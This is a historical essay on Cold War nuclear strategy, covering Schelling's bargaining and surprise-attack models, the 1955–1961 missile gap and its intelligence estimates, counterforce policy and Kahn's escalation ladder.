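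Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, so both cooperated in at least 46 of the 100 rounds, though in equilibrium neither would have cooperated at all. Alchian at first expected both of them to defect. Williams was quicker to see the value of cooperating, and after about ten rounds they were mostly doing so. But Alchian resented Williams's larger winnings and occasionally defected. Williams, who called him "the stinker" in his log, punished him by defecting on the next move. They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected on round 99, and both defected on round 100.

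Nash objected that this was not a fair test of his theory. The players could see each other's earlier choices, so they were playing one long game of 100 rounds, in which each could reward cooperation and punish defection. Strictly, the equilibrium of the long game is also to defect throughout. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players should defect then. Cooperating in round 99 therefore can't win cooperation in round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too, and so on back to round 1. But Nash thought cooperating until the other player defects came very close to an equilibrium, and would be one if nobody knew when the game would end.

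*Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) reported six experiments on whether this part of game theory fitted real behaviour. Flood suggested adding a rule that bargainers split the difference. Later experimenters often found much less cooperation than he and Dresher had. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found more cooperation and attributed the disagreement to differences in how economists and psychologists ran their experiments.

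Nash's objection matters more for nuclear strategy than the score does. An arms race resembles the long game, because each government can answer the other's last move. A successful surprise attack leaves no next round, so the patience that Alchian and Williams showed each other gives little reason to expect governments to hold back from one. If the payoffs of a single round described nuclear rivalry, each side would prefer a successful surprise attack to peace, and both would attack at once. Schelling assumed instead that each side liked peace best, and tried to explain how they might still end up at war.

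### Bargaining with an enemy

Schelling came to strategy from the economics of bargaining, and his best-known ideas used little mathematics. He noticed that people can often coordinate without communicating. He asked an informal sample, many of them from New Haven, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if neither person had been told the place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching their partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. These answers are focal points, choices that stand out enough that each person expects the other to expect them. Logic alone doesn't identify them, and Schelling thought poets might do better at the game than logicians.

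Schelling wanted to know how enemies could keep a war limited when they would not or could not negotiate. If each side has to guess where the other will stop, they are more likely to settle on a conspicuous line, such as a river or a border, than on one that is merely reasonable. The line between nuclear and ordinary weapons is conspicuous in the same way. Schelling's quizzes showed that people who share a culture and want the prize can coordinate like this, but they could not show that American and Soviet commanders would find the same line conspicuous.

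He explained commitment with the example of a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer, as the seller knows. If the buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if the buyer has made an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't go above $16,000, any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in all, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gains by giving up some of his freedom. The tactic can fail if the seller commits first, and there is no sale if both commit to different prices at the same moment. Governments use the same tactic when they station troops in the path of an invasion, so that they would find it hard to stay out of the fighting.

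A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to make believable, since the country that carries it out may be destroyed too. Schelling proposed threatening to create a risk of war instead. He imagined two people in a rowing boat. If one says he will tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. He is more persuasive if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over. In another example, a government sets up a box with a roulette wheel that has a small chance each day of setting off total war, and tells the Russians that the box will keep running until they comply.

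The chance of disaster depends on the size of the risk and how long it lasts. At 1 per cent a week, it is about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year. The threat works, if it does, because the opponent can end the risk early. No government would build the box, but Schelling thought that a limited war or a troop movement created a similar risk, because leaders in a crisis act on bad information and can't fully control what follows. He described the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper on the way down, where a person may slip despite his best efforts. He later gave the Kennedy administration similar advice on Berlin.

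The idea explains how a country can gain from a crisis without being willing to start a war. The risk must be real and partly out of control, or the opponent can ignore it, yet the country that creates it must keep it small. Schelling acknowledged that nobody in such a crisis can be sure how great the danger is.

### The burglar downstairs

Schelling turned to surprise attack in early 1958, while on leave in London from Yale. According to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), the Strategic Air Command had begun keeping up to a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. In April Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, described how a false alarm might send them towards the Soviet Union. Soviet bombers would take off in reply, the two fleets would sight each other over the Arctic, and each side would conclude that the other had attacked. Schelling was more concerned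 with a war that neither side wanted than with the deliberately chosen war that most analysts thought deterrence was meant to prevent.

Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

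The danger depends on how much better it is to strike first than to be struck first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values peace at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100. If it thinks the chance of an attack is $q$, the expected value of waiting is $-100q$. It does better to strike once $q$ is above 60 per cent, even though striking is far worse than peace. Now suppose that the other side's forces can survive an attack and retaliate, which lowers the value of striking first to −95. The threshold rises to 95 per cent, so the country should hold back unless it is almost certain that an attack is coming.

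The RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg worked out the general version. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk". If $V_{p}$ is the value of peace, $V_{1}$ of striking first, $V_{2}$ of being struck first and $V_{b}$ of both sides striking together, it is

$$q^*=\frac{V_p-V_1}{(V_p-V_1)+(V_b-V_2)}.$$

The simple case assumes that a side that strikes suffers the same loss whether or not the other side was about to strike too. If the loss is 80 instead of 60 when both attack at once, the threshold rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

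The formula also covers Wohlstetter's case of a government that already faces defeat. Suppose a losing war or a spreading revolt reduces the value of holding back from 0 to −50. The threshold then drops from 60 per cent to 20 if the other side's forces are vulnerable, but only from 95 to 90 if they are protected, so protection matters most in the crises that strain deterrence most.

Ellsberg used this reasoning against a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles were meant to strengthen deterrence but could weaken it. They would add a little to American retaliation, since a few might survive a Soviet attack, but far more to an American first strike. In the invented figures, suppose they raise Soviet losses from 60 to 62 if the Soviet Union strikes first, and from 100 to 120 if it is struck first. The Soviet threshold for striking first then falls from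 60 per cent to about 52. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American attack.

### How fear might feed on itself

Suppose a government sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival simply wants to attack. By itself that is below the threshold of 60. Suppose it also sees a 35 per cent chance that the rival, if it doesn't want to attack, will do so anyway out of fear. The total is then

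$$1-(1-0.40)(1-0.35)=0.61,$$

and the government should strike. If the rival reasons the same way, its fear was justified. A threshold of 95 per cent would leave both of them a long way from war.

Schelling considered a calculation of this kind, with further terms for what each side thinks the other thinks, and found it unsatisfactory. The 35 per cent was another guess rather than a result of the model, and every further layer of suspicion needed a new guess. He wanted to know whether the fear would grow by itself if both sides reasoned well.

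Schelling set up a game in which each side received 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attacked and −0.5 for being surprised. Each side also had a known probability of attacking when it should not, through madness or by accident. With these payoffs, a side should attack if the other's probability of doing so is above 50 per cent. To Schelling's disappointment, the two sides' fears did not build on each other. If both probabilities were below the threshold, each side could see that the other had no reason to strike, and the probabilities stayed the same. If either was above it, both sides were certain to attack.

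Schelling's models produced a spiral of mutual fear only after he stopped treating attack as a deliberate decision. In his next model, each side has a warning system that can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. A government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. When it becomes more afraid of a surprise attack, it tells its officers to act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. The other side sees the greater danger and does the same.

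In a simplified version of the process, each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake when it has nothing to fear, and that chance rises by half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Each side responds to the other's 2 per cent by going to 3, then to 3.5, then to 3.75, and both settle at 4. If each adds nine-tenths of a point instead, they settle at 20 per cent, and if each adds a full point or more, they never settle. Schelling's general condition for settling was that the two sides' responses, multiplied together, must be less than 1, so one nervous government need not set off the spiral if the other is calm enough.

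Schelling therefore concluded that both sides would be safer if both made their warning systems less sensitive. If they were equally unlikely to attack on purpose, and any agreement had to treat them alike, the best agreement was to have no warning systems. A country might also gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by giving up some of its own ability to achieve surprise. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

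He also saw that an agreement would be hard to enforce, because inspectors could examine a radar station but not how much evidence a commander would demand before acting. The advice on warning would have surprised RAND, where Wohlstetter's group had spent years trying to get bombers off the ground faster. The group's fail-safe rule dealt with part of the problem, but a Soviet radar operator watching the bombers approach could not know that they would turn back.

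### Where "stability" came from

Schelling called his model "stable" if the two probabilities returned to their resting point after a disturbance. Wilson, a historian of science who interviewed Schelling before his death in 2016, traces this idea to macroeconomics, though strategists have usually assumed that it came from game theory or followed from the logic of deterrence. Schelling trained as a Keynesian economist in the 1940s and spent his early career building models of national income. In these models, income and spending determine each other, and a "multiplier" measures how far an initial change spreads. Economists test whether such a model is stable by drawing a curve for each relationship and checking how the curves cross. Schelling used the same test in 1958, with the same terms and the same rule that one curve must cut the other "from below".

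Schelling saw no connection between the two subjects when Wilson asked him, so the case for one rests on their closely similar mathematics. Schelling may also have had another source. In 1957 Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist who had taken up peace research, published a long essay on Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races, which also used crossing lines to separate stable from unstable cases. Wilson leaves open whether Schelling had seen the essay in time to draw on it. Schelling had read it by 1960, when he called it "magnificent" in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict*.

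At this stage Schelling's idea of stability had nothing to do with protected forces. His paper did not distinguish first from second strikes, and Wilson found no sign that he had read RAND's secret base studies. The two ideas came together over the following months. In May 1958, a month after Schelling's draft reached RAND, Wohlstetter began to speak of the "stability" of the balance of terror. In September, while revising *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he called the balance unstable, then crossed out the word and wrote that it took ingenuity to devise a "stable equilibrium". Schelling spent the next year at RAND and learned from Wohlstetter in turn. By December he was defining a stable balance as one in which neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back. His *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) called for forces that need not fire at the first alarm.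 Brodie and Henry Kissinger soon used "stability" in the same way, and it later became a standard aim of arms treaties.

Wilson concludes that strategists attached a borrowed idea, stability, to policies they already favoured. That is largely right about Wohlstetter, who had been recommending protected bombers for years. But the word was not wholly new to nuclear strategy. Wilson cites a 1956 article by C. W. Sherwin, who called the situation truly stable when one side's forces and cities were safe and the other side's were not. Schelling added an explanation of how a balance might break down when nobody wanted it to.

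The mathematics brought in the assumption that each side keeps treating the other's current level of danger as fixed, even as it changes. Schelling's teacher William Fellner had warned economists about a similar assumption in models of two competing firms, since real firms would notice that they were always wrong. Keynesian economists also rejected unstable models because the actual economy plainly kept going. Deterrence had lasted only about a decade, so nobody had comparable grounds for confidence in it. Wilson thinks Schelling's training helps explain why he believed a nuclear crisis could absorb a deliberate shock, which is plausible but hard to prove.

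The word "stable" is also easy to misread. In the model, it means that the danger settles at some level, which need not be low. Wilson drew the curves for one set of invented figures, and at the stable point each side has about a 68 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, which leaves roughly one chance in ten that neither does. Strategists who called a balance stable nearly always meant that war was unlikely, but stability in the model does not guarantee that.

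### Rapoport, Green and the blame on game theory

By the mid-1960s critics blamed game theory for what they disliked in nuclear strategy. Rapoport knew the theory well and had run experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he argued that strategists assigned probabilities to events that had never happened, and that people who think of another nation as an opponent in a game stop asking whether their own aims are right. He took the prisoner's dilemma to show that two players who each reason correctly for themselves can do worse than two who trust each other.

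Schelling reviewed the book that year. He reduced it to two claims, that strategic thinking is bad and that game theory is to blame, and rejected both. In a line that Wilson quotes, he called the claim about game theory "not a bad guess" but a wrong one. He held this view for the rest of his life, and was a little puzzled to receive the Nobel prize in 2005 for work in game theory.

The record mostly supports him. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours on the standard textbook, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions*, and used its payoff tables to set out problems. But he drew focal points from quizzes and commitment from the study of bargaining, and he gave up on his surprise-attack game halfway through the paper because it did not produce the spiral he was looking for. Martin Shubik, himself a game theorist, noted in a 1961 review that formal theory could have helped Schelling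 a good deal and that there was little evidence he had used it. Ellsberg said he was not trying to define a game, and described his framework as, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions". Ellsberg's threshold requires only the ordinary rule for choosing between gambles.

This clears game theory of most of the blame but doesn't fully answer the criticism. In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green argued more broadly that deterrence theorists presented political and moral judgments as technical findings, including judgments about what the Soviet Union wanted and what losses a country could accept. He also said they assumed governments would behave rationally in a crisis. Schelling could answer the point about rationality, since he offered it as a benchmark and wrote at length about accidents and loss of control. He had a weaker answer to the point about judgments,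 because the analysts chose the payoffs in these models.

The case for protected forces survives large changes in the numbers, because anything that makes striking first nearly as bad as being struck first raises the threshold, whatever scale the analyst uses. The case for risky threats is much weaker, because it depends on how leaders and their officers behave when frightened, which no table of payoffs contains. Even the simple threshold requires a figure for how the Soviet government saw its own prospects, which nobody at RAND could observe. With American forces vulnerable, changing that figure from 0 to −50 lowered the threshold from 60 per cent to 20.

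## The missile gap and the problem of knowing the opponent, 1955 to 1961

Between 1955 and 1961, many American officials and analysts twice believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in long-range weapons, first in bombers and then in missiles. Both times the Soviet Union was far behind. RAND's reasoning about surprise attack was mostly sound, but it depended on figures for the Soviet force that were wrong.

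The bomber scare was short. In 1955, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*. The 1960 estimate was 135. The forecasters had assumed that if the Soviet Union could build intercontinental bombers, it would want a large fleet of them, as the United States did. By the time this error could have made people wary of the next forecast, they were already worrying about missiles.

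### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Five weeks later President Eisenhower received a secret report from a panel of outside experts. H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired RAND's board, had organised the panel, and more than ninety people took part. The administration had asked how best to protect civilians in a nuclear war, and the panel concluded that the best protection was a bomber force that could survive an attack and retaliate.

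Their report, which the Joint Committee on Defense Production published as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), gave much the same advice as R-290 on radar, shelters and quick take-off. The panel set a target of about 500 bombers able to take off within the warning time, and wanted to raise the initial ICBM force from 80 to 600 and build fallout shelters across the country. The military measures would cost $19 billion over five years and civilian protection another $25 billion, when the whole defence budget was $38 billion a year. In the report's closing pages, which Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Gaither Report, 1957* reproduces, the panel warned that SAC might be "almost completely vulnerable" to Soviet missiles by 1959.

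The panel had little evidence for that date, and acknowledged having "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. On Soviet intentions, it reported finding nothing to refute the conclusion that they were expansionist, so it was treating expansion as the starting assumption and asking the evidence to disprove it. It also warned that Soviet military spending might be double America's within a decade. It got this result by extending the growth of the 1950s while holding American spending constant. (Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7 per cent a year.)

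Eisenhower did not adopt the programme, though defence spending rose slightly. Kennedy (1958) predicted in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* that the most critical years of the gap would be 1960 to 1964, and he made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

### Forecasts without sightings

The official numbers came from National Intelligence Estimates, joint forecasts by the CIA, the State Department and the armed services in which any of them could record a dissent. The early ones were very high. The Strategy Bridge cites a 1957 forecast of 1,000 Soviet delivery vehicles by mid-1961. The later estimates, which the State Department has since published, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show how the figure for ICBMs on launchers at that same date came down:

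| Date of estimate | Main figure for mid-1961 | Lowest view | Highest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | About 140 (Army, Navy) | Towards 200 (Air Force, State Department, Joint Staff) |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 50 (Army, Navy) | 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | 125 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | None lower | About 50 (Air Force) |

The agencies differed even more in their forecasts. In August 1960 the CIA expected 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Army and Navy expected 200, and the Air Force expected 700.

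The forecasters had almost no direct evidence. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the estimate of August 1960, admitted that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site, three years after the first Soviet ICBM test. They therefore relied partly on reasoning about what Soviet planners would want. The February estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, had calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviet Union a very good chance of severely damaging SAC's bases and unprotected missile sites. Most of the agencies thought the Soviet government would settle for fewer. The Air Force thought it wanted "decisive military superiority" and would have 880 by mid-1964. RAND had studied what a capable attacker could do, and the forecasters were now using the answer as evidence of what a real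 government was doing. By August they had found that the calculation gave very different answers under different assumptions, but they still had little other evidence.

The Army's intelligence chief objected that failing to find launch sites was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The strength of this argument depends on how good the search was. The estimators assumed in 1961 that a typical new site would have eight launchers and take more than 18 months to build. On those figures, 150 launchers by mid-1961 meant about 19 sites, all under construction by August 1960. If American intelligence had one chance in five of spotting each site, independently of the others, the chance of missing them all was

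$$0.8^{19}\approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 per cent. At one chance in twenty, it was 38 per cent, and an empty search meant little. Nobody knew which figure was nearer the truth. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, which ended the flights, and they had covered only part of the country.

The Air Force had an interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles because it would operate most of the missiles the United States bought in response. In an interview with The Real News, Daniel Ellsberg recalled that it wanted 10,000 of the new Minuteman missiles. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had an interest in low estimates, which Ellsberg heard Air Force colleagues call treasonous. The low estimates proved the most accurate, but in August 1960 even the Army and Navy expected several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union turned out to have.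 The Air Force's interest can therefore explain only part of the error.

### The photographs

Corona, a secret satellite programme, settled the question. The satellites photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and dropped the film to earth in capsules. By September 1961 the estimators believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (NIE 11-8/1-61, 1961) cut the estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

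Ellsberg, who was working in the Pentagon at the time, writes in his 2017 memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that the new estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, when the United States had about forty. Later writers have often repeated his figure, but the declassified conclusions give only the range of 10 to 25. The low end allowed for the possibility that the Soviet Union could fire from just "a few launchers", at the test range and perhaps Plesetsk, and the high end for sites that the satellites had missed. Ellsberg seems to have been wrong about the estimate, though his figure was close to the actual number of missiles. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) concluded that the first-generation missile had only four launchers at one complex. Even 25 was a small fraction of the 400 to 500 that the estimators had thought necessary for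 a severe blow against SAC.

The Kennedy administration had known for months that the gap was doubtful. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in an interview held by WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and Robert McNamara, the secretary, had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara embarrassed the White House when he told reporters. The government made the point more forcefully on 21 October, when Gilpatric addressed business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts. Without mentioning the satellites, Gilpatric listed 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. He also said that after a surprise attack the United States could still do at least as much damage as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

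Gilpatric later explained, in an interview kept by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, that the speech was aimed at the Soviet Union, which was threatening Western access to Berlin, and at America's worried allies. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and Kennedy was using the speech to tell him that the US government no longer believed it. Ellsberg, who contributed to the speech, came to fear that it had humiliated Khrushchev and helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis a year later, which is possible but hard to establish.

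### Mirror-imaging

The Soviet Union had been building mostly shorter-range missiles. The September estimate credited it with 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, most of them within reach of targets in Western Europe. The number was about the same as before, but the new evidence made the estimators more confident in it.

The Soviet Union had also put enormous effort into shooting down bombers. From 1945 to the early 1960s it spent more on air defence than on strategic offensive forces, according to the historian Steven Zaloga, cited in The Strategy Bridge. In July 1961, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–3–61* (1961) credited it with 350 to 400 operational sites for one type of anti-aircraft missile, each with six launchers. That makes at least 2,100 launchers, compared with 10 to 25 for ICBMs.

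An American planner in the Soviets' position would probably have spent the money differently. Analysts use the term mirror-imaging for predicting an opponent's choices by assuming that he shares one's own aims and habits. Soviet choices made more sense given Soviet history. Germany had invaded in 1941 and bombed Moscow, and Soviet leaders feared another attack from Western Europe. Air defence was a separate service with great influence, and the army, which at first controlled the long-range missiles, cared most about war on the continent.

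Americans had seen some of this evidence. In 1957 the Gaither panel listed 10,000 Soviet fighters and more than 3,600 launching pads for anti-aircraft missiles, but treated them as further signs of Soviet military progress. It could have asked whether such heavy spending on air defence meant that the Soviet government feared an attack more than it wanted to launch one. The answer would still have been uncertain, because good air defences also help an aggressor by stopping the bombers that survive its first strike.

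James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became secretary of defense, wrote in 1968 that strategy "depends on the image of the foe". *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024) quotes his complaint that the American image had swung from "commie rats who only understand force" to partners in détente as urbane and civilised as the Americans. Schlesinger thought that both images assumed an opponent with American values. He also blamed a "Pearl Harbor complex" for the rush to close imaginary gaps. Wohlstetter had used Pearl Harbor to show that governments sometimes take desperate risks, but Schlesinger was suggesting that the memory of the attack had distorted how Americans saw everyone else.

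Schlesinger wanted analysts to study the Soviet Union's history, budgets and military organisations. This was good advice, but the results of such study were hard to turn into numbers. The estimators wrote in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (March 1963) that the evidence did not show the Soviet Union trying even to match the United States in intercontinental weapons. But according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the forecasts of the 1960s were generally too low, because the estimators underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up. Balzer notes that the Soviet Union had 1,572 ICBMs by 1975.

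### Inside RAND

Ellsberg first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958, when the secret forecasts were at their highest. His memoir describes colleagues who believed they were working to save the world, with an urgency he compares to the Manhattan Project's. He spent seventy hours a week reading classified studies. He and Alain Enthoven, another young economist, turned down RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. He loved how bluntly people argued. When he offered an opinion at his first meeting, Herman Kahn, one of RAND's best-known strategists, told him he was absolutely wrong. But his colleagues took for granted that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles and would use any advantage it had.

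Secrecy made this harder to question. The analysts read classified forecasts and came to believe that they knew more than Congress or even the president, although the forecasts rested on very little evidence. Eisenhower did not believe in the missile gap, and they looked down on him as a doddering old man who was always playing golf. The evidence that he was right was classified above top secret, so only a handful of people at RAND could see it. Colleagues in the Pentagon broke the rules to tell Ellsberg the new figure, and he could not pass it on without putting everyone's access at risk.

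The new estimate changed little even for those who heard it. Ellsberg writes that most of his former colleagues questioned it and went on studying SAC's vulnerability. He also cites Raymond Garthoff, an intelligence official who served on a group that reviewed what the new figures meant for American forces. The group decided that those forces were adequate, but nobody asked whether there were too many. By Ellsberg's account, McNamara thought he could justify about 400 Minuteman missiles but settled on 1,000 because he feared that Congress would not accept fewer.

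Ellsberg recalled these events more than half a century later, as a campaigner against nuclear weapons, and his memory for figures is uneven. He told The Real News that in 1961 the CIA's estimate was about 120 missiles and the State Department's about 160, but the official range that June was 50 to 100, and a later document in the State Department's published records gives the highest dissenting estimate as 125. His account of how secrecy worked is more convincing, because it explains why analysts who freely challenged one another did not challenge the forecasts.

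### Was it a mistake to prepare?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, argued in 2022 that the missile gap was the second time leading experts had promoted a race against an opponent who was not racing. The first was the Manhattan Project. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build one. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes the same case more cautiously, arguing that both efforts hastened dangerous weapons and that better intelligence could have delayed them. Belfield was warning people who work on AI, some of whom were hearing claims about a race with China.

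Defenders of the experts reply that they could only act on what they knew. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a hostile government will soon be able to destroy one's country, it makes sense to prepare, even though the preparation will probably prove unnecessary. The Bulletin accepts this argument for 1942, when it thinks the scientists were "surely right" to press for the bomb. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, similarly calls the missile forecasts "reasonable, although erroneous".

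This reply justifies starting to prepare better than it justifies continuing. By late 1944 some of the scientists had learned that there was no German bomb, but only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, resigned. After September 1961 the United States went on to build its 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The reply also justifies some kinds of preparation better than others. Shelters for bombers give the other side little new to fear, but hundreds of extra missiles could also be used to strike first. In 1960 Ellsberg himself objected to putting missiles in Europe for this reason.

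Belfield's history is too simple in places. The Soviet Union did race to test an ICBM, and it won. The United States was already planning its first 80 ICBMs when the Gaither panel asked for 600, and Eisenhower did not take the panel's advice. The experts were right that the Soviet Union was a serious competitor in rockets, but badly wrong about how many ICBMs it would deploy by 1961.

### What was left of RAND's case

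Wohlstetter's main argument never depended on a Soviet lead in missiles, so Ellsberg's conclusion that RAND had been working obsessively on the wrong problem is too sweeping. In comments on Kennedy's speeches, written in about 1960 and printed by Zarate and Sokolski, Wohlstetter objected to the phrase "missile gap" because it compared the two forces before an attack, while he was concerned with what would survive one. Gilpatric used the same test in 1961 to show that the United States was safe. The case against relying on overseas bases also still held, since Soviet medium-range missiles could reach most of them. Alert bombers and shelters were still sensible precautions, and they took years to put in place.

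The timetable proved wrong. Wohlstetter had insisted in the same comments that the government was wrong to deny a "deterrence gap" and that its plans for the 1960s would not assure deterrence. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* had made the danger seem close. But with so few ICBMs, the Soviet Union would have had to rely mainly on bombers and submarines to disarm SAC, and bombers would have given hours of warning if radar detected them. RAND's advice in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* to add protected missiles faster than the government intended also became much less urgent.

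The new figures were less conclusive about Soviet aims. Ellsberg thought they "virtually demolished" the belief that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest, because a government with that aim would have rushed to build missiles while SAC was still exposed. In September 1961 the estimators gave a more technical explanation, that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and concentrate on a better one. They wrote that Soviet leaders still wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. The later build-up fits the estimators' account, but a government might want several hundred missiles for either deterrence or conquest.

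## Escalation theory and its trials in Berlin and Vietnam, 1957 to 1968

A retaliatory force that can survive an attack protects the country that owns it, but it protects that country's allies less. The hardest case was West Berlin, which lay about 110 miles inside East Germany. Roughly 12,000 American, British and French troops held it, surrounded by far larger Soviet and East German armies. If those armies moved in, the United States could accept the loss or start a nuclear war that might destroy its own cities, so its threat to do so was hard to believe.

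In January 1954, John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, threatened to answer aggression with massive retaliation. Brodie recalled in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1965) that almost nobody at the time doubted that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would bring an immediate nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Soviet hydrogen bombs and missiles later weakened that belief. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), thinks it is only a modest exaggeration to say that the classic American writing on deterrence was entirely about defending West Berlin.

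One answer was to prepare for limited war. Korea had shown that the great powers could fight for three years without using nuclear weapons or attacking each other's homelands. In 1957 two political scientists, Robert Osgood and Henry Kissinger, published books urging the United States to prepare for more such wars. Kissinger thought they could include small nuclear weapons, though he soon began to doubt this. Europeans had reason to worry about limited war with or without nuclear weapons. Georges Pompidou, the French premier, later complained that using tactical nuclear weapons would turn Europe into a scorched battleground and leave the United States untouched.

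Nobody knew what would keep a limited war limited. People began to call the growth of such a war "escalation", a word that Brodie in 1965 still described as new to military usage. He noticed that they used it both for a deliberate decision to fight at a higher level of violence and for a process that neither side could stop. Strategists wanted to threaten deliberate escalation without setting off a process they couldn't control.

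### Counterforce and "no cities"

William Kaufmann, a political scientist at RAND, proposed a way to fight even a general nuclear war with restraint. If the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe, the United States would attack Soviet bombers, missiles and bases, spare the cities, and keep a large force in reserve. With few weapons left and all their cities still to lose, Soviet leaders would have a strong reason to spare American cities and stop fighting. Aiming at military forces is called counterforce.

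According to RAND's own history, many of its analysts joined the Defense Department and the National Security Council when Kennedy took office in 1961. Kaufmann became an adviser to Robert McNamara, who presented the idea of attacking military targets but sparing cities to NATO ministers at a secret meeting in Athens in May 1962. McNamara told them that a war in 1966 might kill about 25 million Americans if both sides attacked only military targets, and about 75 million if they also attacked cities. He made the policy public that June at the University of Michigan, in what became known as the "no cities" speech.

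The 50 million lives were a good reason to plan for restraint, but the plan needed Soviet cooperation. Many military targets were close to cities, and a Soviet government with few missiles could hardly hold some back while American missiles were destroying the rest. Soviet spokesmen rejected the idea as preparation for a first strike. Their concern was reasonable, because a force that could disarm the Soviet Union after an invasion of Europe could also disarm it before one, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to fire early in a crisis. The policy also set no limit on the size of the American force, because every new Soviet missile was a new target. The Air Force used this to ask for more weapons, and McNamara soon stopped accepting counterforce as a basis for such requests.

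### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, objected to the assumption that all nuclear wars would be equally bad. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which RAND describes as a national bestseller, he set out a table of possible outcomes, ranging from two million American deaths and a one-year economic recovery to 160 million deaths and a recovery that took a century. Kahn thought these differences mattered a great deal, and that shelters and evacuation could make the outcome less severe.

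Kahn also separated three tasks that people lumped together as deterrence. The first was to deter a direct attack on the United States, which protected bombers could do. The second was to deter an extreme provocation, such as an invasion of Europe, by threatening to strike first. The third was to deter smaller provocations by threatening a proportionate response. Kahn thought the second threat would be believable only if the country could survive carrying it out, which was part of his case for civil defence. His casualty figures depended on guesses about fallout, shelters and economic recovery that nobody could check. Emptying the cities in a crisis might also convince the Soviet government that an American attack was coming.

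In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn arranged the steps from a diplomatic quarrel to all-out war as a ladder of 44 rungs. Six thresholds divided the rungs into seven groups.

| Rungs | Group | An example | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | 2: political, economic and diplomatic gestures | Don't rock the boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | 6: significant mobilisation | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
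| 10–20 | Intense crises | 12: large conventional war | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | 21: local nuclear war, to make an example | Central sanctuary |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | 26: a demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland | Central war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | 37: a counterforce attack that avoids cities | City targeting |
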